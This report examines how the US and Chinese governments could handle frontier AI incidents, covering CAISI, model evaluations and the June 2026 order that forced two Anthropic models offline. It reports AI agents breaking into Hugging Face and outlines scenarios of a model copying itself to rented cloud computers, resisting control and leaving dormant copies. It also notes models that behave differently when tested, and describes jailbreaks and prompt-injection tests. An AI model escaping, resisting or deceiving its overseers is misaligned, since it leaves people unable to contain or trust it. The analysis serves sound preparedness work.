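# Government capacity for AI safety in China and the United States

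## What a government needs to handle a frontier AI incident

Companies in the United States and China develop most of the world's leading AI models. Both governments have begun to test those models and plan for serious accidents and attacks, but neither has put one institution in charge. How well either government could cope depends on its capacity, meaning its staff, skills, money, computing power, access to models, legal authority and coordination.

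A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The same model can write text, produce software, analyze images and operate a computer. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents are riskier because people have less chance to step in before a failure does damage.

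A frontier AI incident is an event in which a frontier model or agent causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. The cause may be misuse, as when someone uses a model to break into a network or to help make a biological weapon. It may be malfunction, as when a model gives dangerously wrong instructions to power plant operators. Or it may be loss of control, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

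Officials and researchers disagree about whether near misses should count as AI incidents. In May 2026, two staff members of NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards institute, proposed working definitions in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). Under these definitions, an attack on an AI system counts even if it has only created imminent danger, while misuse or a malfunction counts only if the AI has already caused harm. The White House's AI Action Plan had asked NIST ten months earlier to bring AI into existing incident-response practice, and the basic terms were still in draft.

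*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) tests a set of escalation criteria on ten incidents and compares the criteria with the reporting rules in California and the European Union. Those rules mostly require a developer to report only after harm has occurred, so the theft of a model may go unreported because the developer often can't see what the thief does with it. In public health, by contrast, a country must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. But if the threshold is so low that widespread, continuous harms keep an alarm permanently on, the alarm gives officials no useful information.

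### The six steps of a response

Computer-security teams have a standard routine, published by NIST: prepare, detect and analyze, contain and recover, then review. Existing proposals for handling a loss of control follow it closely, according to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026). For a government, which usually neither runs the system nor sees inside it, the work has six steps: detection, notification, technical diagnosis, decision, containment and learning. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful scenario for thinking through these steps, in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself to rented cloud computers.

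The developer is the one most likely to notice an incident, because detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research institute RAND. To detect incidents itself, a government needs people who have tested the model before release, intelligence on likely attackers, and a way to track who is using large amounts of computing power. A known weakness of testing before release is that models increasingly recognize tests and may behave differently in them.

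Next, the developer, the cloud company or a victim has to tell the government. This requires a legal duty to report, a clear definition of what to report, protection for employees who come forward, an office that knows it is responsible for receiving reports, and a deadline. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a deadline of 24 hours from discovery. However, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides about the work of the industry's Frontier Model Forum, cautions against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. A brief first alert followed by a fuller report would partly meet both concerns. The slides also describe it as a common pitfall to assume that a duty to report can substitute for the ability to respond.

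Once the report arrives, officials must work out what the model did, how it did it and whether it is still active. They need access to the model and its logs, computers powerful enough to rerun it, and specialists who can interpret the results. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven advantages that AI firms hold over outsiders in legal disputes, including possession of the model, the data, the expertise and the technical infrastructure. Officials investigating an incident face much the same difficulty. An outsider without the expertise may not even know which records to request.

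The diagnosis also affects which response is sensible. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, from cases in which an AI system works against its controllers. For accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers, installed beforehand by engineers, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. A system that resists control can adapt to each measure, so in those cases Gruetzemacher favors a planned series of increasingly strong measures.

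A government may have to make the decision within hours and on poor evidence. It needs an official with the legal authority to decide, agreed thresholds for declaring an emergency, and a quick way to consult other agencies. In the runaway-model scenario, Mengesha and colleagues ask which agency would be responsible and which law would let it order a shutdown or gain access to the cloud provider. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

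Containment means stopping the harm, for instance by suspending accounts, cutting off computing power or isolating a network. Companies control most of these accounts, computers and networks, so a government needs either their cooperation or the power to compel it, plus technical teams that know what to ask for. Somani and colleagues argue that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough against a capable AI system. Officials still have work to do after the system stops, because a dormant copy on another machine could restart the harm once they lift the restrictions. Drastic measures, such as shutting down a regional network, also cause serious damage themselves.

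Aviation is a good model for learning from incidents. International rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, which gives pilots and airlines less reason to hide them. An AI equivalent would need investigators with a right to company records, a way to pass lessons to other developers, and regular practice. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, recommended joint exercises for government, companies and nonprofits, and called for AI companies to help update the government's cyber-response playbooks.

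Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 things that a government might need to be able to do in an AI crisis and rated 13 of them against a library of scenarios. They judged that even a competent government could improvise only one of the 13. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable at once, so a government with only some of them might do no better than one with none. Cyber and biological crises looked more manageable in their pilot because existing institutions could take on some of the work. The researchers did the rating themselves and treat the numbers as tentative.

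### Why nuclear power and aviation are imperfect guides

Governments have usually been in a stronger position to manage earlier dangerous technologies than they are with frontier AI. The US government built the first nuclear weapons itself. Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft type, and crash investigators can collect the wreckage. The US car safety agency runs its own crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts this with the voluntary arrangements for AI.

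Private firms hold frontier AI systems and most of the expertise and evidence about them. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published by Asia Society's Center for China Analysis in June 2026, calls this a first for a technology of such importance, which is debatable because the airplane also began in private hands. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, so a government cannot easily build its own to study. Developers also have commercial reasons not to share what they know.

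*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that governments also struggle to recruit and keep specialists and to keep up with each new generation of models. The paper advocates private auditors under public oversight, so it naturally emphasizes the state's weaknesses. There is at least one counterexample: since April 2024, the US Energy Department's nuclear-security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear-proliferation risks in a top-secret setting. However, the government already had the classified information and scientists in that field.

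A government cannot stop an open-weight model by ordering its developer to switch off its own service, because every other copy would keep running. The developer has published the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) emphasize in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model later but cannot undo the release. The developer also cannot see who is using the model or make people who have already downloaded it install a fix.

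Open-weight models do have some advantages for a government. Officials can examine them without asking permission, which helps with diagnosis, and defenders can run them on their own machines during an incident. The largest models still take substantial computing power and skill to operate, which limits who could misuse them. Tse and colleagues, of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, saw no substantial evidence that open release makes loss of control more likely. They worry mainly about misuse and the inability to recall a released model.

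### The expertise–authority gap

Even a government with good technicians and strong laws may have what Asia Society calls an expertise–authority gap, where the bodies that understand frontier models are not the ones with the power to act. In an incident, this gap would make it hard to get from diagnosis to decision, because the people able to read the logs could not order a shutdown, and those able to order one would have to rely on someone else's reading.

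The Asia Society analysis maps both governments by five functions:

- Technical evaluation: finding out what a model can do and how it behaves.
- National-security review: judging what those abilities mean for cyberattacks, weapons and intelligence.
- Industrial policy: weighing the consequences for companies and the wider economy.
- Diplomacy: dealing with other governments, including over an incident that crosses borders.
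- Political authorization: obtaining a decision from leaders whom the agencies will follow.

In the United States, these five functions are spread across separate agencies, and none combines them all. China has many regulators with a claim on AI, but no body that both specializes in judging the risks of frontier models and has authority across the relevant fields. This comparison of mandates is meant to explain why talks between the two countries may stall. It does not measure how any agency performed in an emergency, and the analysis treats mistrust and strategic rivalry as more fundamental obstacles to cooperation.

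### Safety institutes and the other bodies

AI safety institutes were an early attempt to put technical expertise inside government. Britain and the United States founded theirs in late 2023, and other countries followed. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, groups their work into technical research and evaluations, standards, and international cooperation. The evaluations include testing models for dangerous capabilities or behavior before public release, which helps most with detecting and diagnosing incidents. China had no such institute at first, though several state-linked organizations did similar work.

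The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (MeriTalk, *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. CAISI remains the more familiar name.

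The newest US body is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced on October 4, 2026 (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It has 120 days to report on AI risks, and its charter reportedly includes the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

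Unlike CAISI, China's main AI regulator can require AI providers to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Under rules from 2023, this requirement applies to providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
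| **Washington** | |
| CAISI | Tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers; cannot block a release |
| NIST | Sets technical standards; houses CAISI |
| NSA | Gathers signals intelligence; has strong cyber and AI expertise |
| CISA | Leads civilian cyber defense |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Advises the president; has concentrated on promoting AI |
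| Energy Department | Tests models for nuclear risks in classified settings |
| State and Treasury Departments | State handles diplomacy and arms control; Treasury leads the trade talks that produced the US–China AI dialogue |
| **Beijing** | |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content, data and generative AI services |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Runs industrial policy and technical standards; its think tank CAICT evaluates models |
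| TC260 | Writes national cybersecurity standards and the AI Safety Governance Framework |
| CNCERT/CC | Serves as the national computer-emergency response center |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Handle cybercrime, enforcement and intelligence |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans investment and AI infrastructure |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Represents China in AI talks; cannot direct the domestic regulators |
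| CnAISDA | Links existing institutes and represents them abroad as China's AI safety institute |

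## The US testing center, CAISI

CAISI is the main US government body for testing frontier models. The Commerce Department created it in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, as the AI Safety Institute. Its remit then covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Under Biden, it drafted guidelines for developers, tested models jointly with its British counterpart and co-hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar institutes, according to NIST's list of its announcements.

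The center's mission narrowed when it was renamed CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). NIST (2025) described the new CAISI as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

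NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's current home page, lists all of its tasks. CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and the examples given are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. The center must also compare American models with those of adversaries, look for backdoors in foreign systems, and resist foreign regulation that the administration considers burdensome. The second renaming, in autumn 2026, seems to have changed little except the vocabulary, because the sentence about industry's point of contact is the one NIST used in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

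### Testing by agreement

Developers voluntarily give CAISI access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed in May 2026. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a handful.

Developers often supply these models with their safeguards reduced or removed. A refusal doesn't show a tester what the model could do for an attacker who found a way around it. For the comparisons in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI tested three American models with their system-level safeguards (the separate filters a company runs around a model) switched off. It left the model-level safeguards (refusals learned in training) in place, so the scores may still understate what the models could do with every protection gone.

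Some tests need secret information, such as what makes a weapon design work, so the agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI relies on other agencies for this work. Since November 2024 it has chaired the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings in specialists from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI's own job is to lead the unclassified evaluations.

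In an incident, this arrangement could save hours of diagnosis, since CAISI's staff might already know the model and whom to call at the company. But a voluntary testing agreement doesn't give CAISI the legal power to demand logs. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from summer 2026, also points out that neither federal officials nor the AI companies are legally required to listen to the center.

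### What an evaluation involves: DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and published the results on May 1 (CAISI, 2026). Staff ran the model on cloud computers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's published scores to check that they had set it up correctly.

CAISI used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in five fields. Several resemble written exams, while others require the model to work as an agent. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and in PortBench the model has to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language. For the agent tasks, CAISI gave every model the same simple agent software and the same limit on how much text it could process.

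Two of the nine tests were largely or wholly private. CAISI built PortBench itself and has not released it, and only a few outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it used. Private tests matter because a developer may train a model on published questions, by accident or otherwise, and the model will then look more capable than it is.

| Benchmark (% of tasks solved) | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
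|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated from part of the test) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | no score | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
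| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| **Combined score** | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are OpenAI models, and Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's.

To get the combined score, CAISI borrowed item response theory, a method for marking exams whose questions vary in difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

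p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

so a model whose ability exactly matches a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including some older ones. It then put the abilities on a scale where every extra 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 finished 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

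By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. According to DeepSeek's own figures, it matched models that were only two months old. The results differ mostly because of the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics contests but did much worse on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

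CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick the ones that made American models look good. But it had to decide how to combine them, and it gave the five fields equal weight. ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test of the nine, therefore counts as much as the three mathematics contests combined. A comparison based mainly on mathematics would give a gap much smaller than eight months.

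In the same evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American model in ability and price, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

For incident response, the hacking score is probably the most useful number, because officials can use it to estimate what an attacker with this model could attempt. The evaluation did not examine whether the model would deceive its users or act outside its instructions. Testing agents by their results also has a more general weakness, which the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor illustrates in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) with the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking can miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way. PortBench has this limitation, since its score depends on how many hidden checks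 the finished program passes.

### Money, staff and the comparison with Britain

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because only some include a federal loan. Associated Press gives $10 million a year, the amount Congress appropriated for fiscal year 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives an operating budget of about $15 million. Its figure includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology.

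The same difference explains why reports disagree on how much more money the UK's AI Security Institute has. The Associated Press says about eight times as much as CAISI, using the $10 million base, and Transformer says almost six times, using the $15 million base. Both multiples imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the second of which ended on September 30, 2026, so the lower base is the better guide to what CAISI can count on.

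IFP estimated that the tasks the administration's AI Action Plan gives to CAISI would cost $84 million a year. A minimal CAISI, with basic evaluations and little international work, would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the administration has requested for 2027. IFP wants a larger CAISI, and it checked its estimates against staffing at the British institute, so the similarity between $84 million and the British budget is not independent evidence that the figure is right. Still, it is hard to dispute that CAISI needs more money. If the United States spent the same share of its national budget on testing as Britain does, CAISI would get $850 million.

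Most of the estimated cost is for staff, whom the federal government struggles to hire. IFP budgets computing power at only 8% of the cost of staff and overhead. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington was capped at $195,200 in 2025, and IFP thinks senior researchers and team leaders would need more than that to turn down industry jobs. NIST has ways around the limit, including special senior posts for scientists and the "excepted service", which lets agencies hire outside the usual competitive process. It can also borrow people temporarily from universities and other agencies, but IFP considers this too piecemeal to sustain even the minimal version of the center.

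Conflict-of-interest rules also make hiring difficult, because a researcher who leaves an AI company to test its models may have to give up shares worth many years of a government salary.

Transformer reports that many people consider CAISI's staff among the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. But CAISI has less than a third as many staff as the British institute.

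The British institute also seems to find more weaknesses in its testing. Transformer looked at the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models. Both companies listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. But companies decide what goes into such documents, and CAISI may have reported problems that they kept private. CAISI has done some work on Anthropic's safeguards. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes the company as saying that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic was then trying to get its models back on the market, so the claim would be more convincing if it came from CAISI.

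The British institute has more influence than CAISI because it is better connected. Neither is a regulator, so legal power does not explain the difference. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, as interim director. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation. CAISI, by contrast, had little influence on the June 2026 decision to force two Anthropic models off the market, even though it seems to have tested them days before, according to Transformer. More money alone would not have brought CAISI into that discussion.

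### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job. But the department told Mitchell that it selected someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities.

Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the administration at the time. It had declined to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. Some officials believed that this dispute caused the removal, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. If they were right, the administration removed a specialist for having worked at one of the few companies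 where people learn to build frontier models, which probably made recruitment harder.

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, took over instead. He resigned in July, after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. That may be true, but the department's April announcement called Fall the center's "next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without suggesting that he would serve only briefly. The department gave Reuters no reason for his departure (*Head of US AI safety agency resigns*).

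Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST on June 30, also became acting director of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but Associated Press reported on November 8 that the center still had none. CAISI therefore had a part-time head in the months after the Hugging Face attack, and he was also new to running NIST, the much larger institute that oversees it.

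### How far the publication halt reached

In early June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among them, according to Hindustan Times. The halt was to last while the administration implemented its new executive order, which gave security agencies a leading role in testing models for hacking ability. CAISI continued testing internally.

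The White House had already had the center take down its May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The cooperation apparently continued, since Reuters still listed all three companies as partners in July.

Officials disagreed about the reasons for the halt. Some took it as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others complained that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. A reasonable argument for secrecy is that a detailed public ranking of models by hacking ability is useful to hackers.

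OpenAI lobbied for the center. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on June 26 to ask that CAISI be allowed to publish as freely as possible. He argued that open results help other researchers, and that CAISI had warned American businesses about insecure Chinese models through its reports on DeepSeek (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He also praised the NSA's cyber expertise and wanted the agency to work with CAISI.

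On July 17, about five weeks after news of the halt, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI. Z.AI had released the model on June 16, and CAISI had finished its 21-page report by July 8.

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, similar overall to an OpenAI model from six months earlier. This six-month gap is not directly comparable with DeepSeek's eight-month gap, because the GLM-5.2 report left out the abstract-reasoning test on which DeepSeek had done badly.

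CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to help with hacking. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when working as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks on known software flaws. On a longer version of the agent test, with 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it scored 21% of the available points, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

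GLM-5.2 was harder to hijack than other open-weight Chinese models. Hijacking means hiding instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. GLM-5.2 was more forthcoming than the American models on sensitive biology questions. CAISI warned that anyone who runs the model on their own computers can remove its safeguards.

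So the halt was not a complete ban. The report also contained scores for American models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had at first restricted to about 40 organizations because of its hacking ability. One plausible explanation is that officials made an exception for Chinese models and allowed American ones as a comparison. Such reports serve the administration's aim of showing that the United States is ahead. Since the renaming, the individual models in NIST's list of announcements up to June 2026 had been DeepSeek's, so such an exception would have preserved much of what CAISI used to publish. Officials may instead have approved just this one report.

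The center does not seem to have fully resumed publishing after that. Members of Congress asked in August why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press described the center as no longer publishing its research. In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the only news item on NIST's page for the center.

The halt mainly affects learning, the last step of a response. CAISI can still brief agencies and developers privately, but hospitals, utilities, smaller AI companies and outside researchers lose a source of independent results at a time when they have more reason to want one.

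### Closer to the White House

Reuters, citing The Information, reported that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

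Critics fear that political staff could now alter or bury inconvenient findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

The events of June fit Toh's concern better than the fear of industry influence. Cairncross, who helped impose the publication halt, wanted security to count for more in testing, while OpenAI was asking the government to strengthen CAISI. The White House advisers most worried about slowing the industry, such as the investor David Sacks, were wary of strict testing regardless of who ran it. CAISI may still face pressure to go easy on companies, but that was not the obvious cause of the halt.

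Supporters of the move hope it will bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. The hope for prominence is reasonable, because the center's tests had little effect on the Anthropic decision in June and its leaders are unlikely to have less influence inside the White House. During an incident, a specialist who reports directly to the national cyber director could get a diagnosis to a decision-maker much faster than one whose findings have to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department. This would narrow the expertise–authority gap for the few officials who move, but their colleagues at NIST would still do most of the testing, with three fewer senior people.

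CAISI may also have had little independence left to lose. According to Reuters' summary, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier, which would be around April, the month of Burns's removal. No law sets out CAISI's responsibilities or protects its director, so the White House could already replace its leaders and stop its reports while the center was part of the Commerce Department. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

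## The June 2026 executive order and the withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gives security agencies the main role in testing new models and makes participation voluntary for developers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, a much older power, to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

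The order was a response to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials since April. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump postponed signing a nearly identical draft in late May, after the White House had already invited AI executives. The main dispute was over how long the government should have a model before anyone else does. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that an earlier proposal allowed 90 days and the signed order allows 30.

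### How a model becomes "covered"

The order's central term is "covered frontier model", which means a model whose hacking ability exceeds a secret threshold. The process has five steps:

1. Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". They consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of NIST.
2. The director of the NSA sets the threshold, after consulting several of the same officials.
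3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
4. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still be within the framework. They also come before the trusted-partner stage, so the public may wait much longer than a month. CAISI took about three weeks to finish its report on GLM-5.2, a model that anyone could download. Thirty days is therefore probably enough to test a model, but it leaves little time to fix a serious weakness and test again.

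Developers have no obligations under the framework. They don't have to ask whether a model is covered, hand it over for testing, fix any problems the testers find or wait for the results. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. According to an analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, Trump had little choice, because a compulsory scheme would have needed authority from Congress, through either an existing statute or a new one.

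The framework covers only hacking. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or one that tended to evade human control, unless the model was also very good at hacking.

### What each agency brings

The NSA has the technical skill to judge a model's hacking ability and the intelligence data to judge who might exploit it, but no outsider checks its assessments. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. She proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, review the assessments. These centers already have secure facilities and defense contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But the review would take time, and the order allows only 30 days.

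CISA is responsible for helping the organizations least able to defend themselves. It can give binding instructions to civilian federal agencies, but it can only offer tools and advice to the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the order mentions. CISA had about 3,400 employees when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and lost roughly a third of them within a year.

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has access to the president's staff and a mandate to coordinate the agencies. His office is not a testing laboratory, which may be one reason the White House later wanted CAISI's senior officials close by. Formally, his role is mostly to advise other agencies when they consult him, but he negotiated directly with Anthropic in June.

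The order requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate their searches for software flaws, confirm what they find and decide which flaws to patch first. This looks more like work for CISA or NIST, though the Treasury understands the banks that AI-assisted hackers might attack and leads the AI talks with Beijing. Lawfare tentatively suggests that one reason for the choice is the large part Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has played in AI policy since Mythos. If that is right, the arrangement may end when he leaves office.

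The order does not mention the Energy Department, although the department's nuclear-security agency and laboratories had been running classified tests of Anthropic's models for two years. Their knowledge of which nuclear information is dangerous does not help set a threshold for hacking. The order directs agencies to coordinate with others "as appropriate", so they may still bring the department in.

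None of these agencies received new money. Trump told the budget office to check whether existing grant programs had funds for AI tools that detect software flaws, and the personnel office to widen one hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.

The Commerce Department has only a consulting role in the testing framework, through the director of NIST, and the order does not name CAISI. But Commerce also administers export controls, which gave it a way to stop a release.

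### How the government withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on June 9. They shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Fable 5, meant for the general public, had strong protections against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only members of Project Glasswing could use it. Glasswing lets organizations selected by Anthropic find and fix flaws in their own software.

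The US government had already helped test Fable's safeguards, along with the British AI Security Institute and private testers, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

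The NSA did object, though apparently not directly to Anthropic. It had been pressing for emergency export controls before the launch, according to Washington Post reporting summarized in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Part of the reason was a dispute about who could use Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to the company said Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked. If these accounts are right, the government's leading cyber agency had serious doubts before the release, but nobody made a clear request to Anthropic based on them.

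Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5 and promptly told Anthropic. The White House found out when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a June 11 call with officials that had been scheduled about something else. They sent him to Bessent, and Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening and the next morning, according to Axios. The notification step therefore worked within days of the launch, but it depended partly on luck and on Jassy's access to senior officials.

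The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on Friday, June 12, trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused and that the administration then acted reluctantly (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). But a source at Anthropic said that a call at 1 p.m. gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of an unspecified national-security threat. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that there had been no earlier warning.

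Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a license before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, whether abroad or in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

Trump personally approved the decision, but it is less clear who initiated it. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Lutnick called Amodei at Trump's direction. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* summarizes a Wall Street Journal account in which Bessent and other officials made the decision and Trump then signed off. When Amodei called Lutnick to say that the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this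 was the goal.

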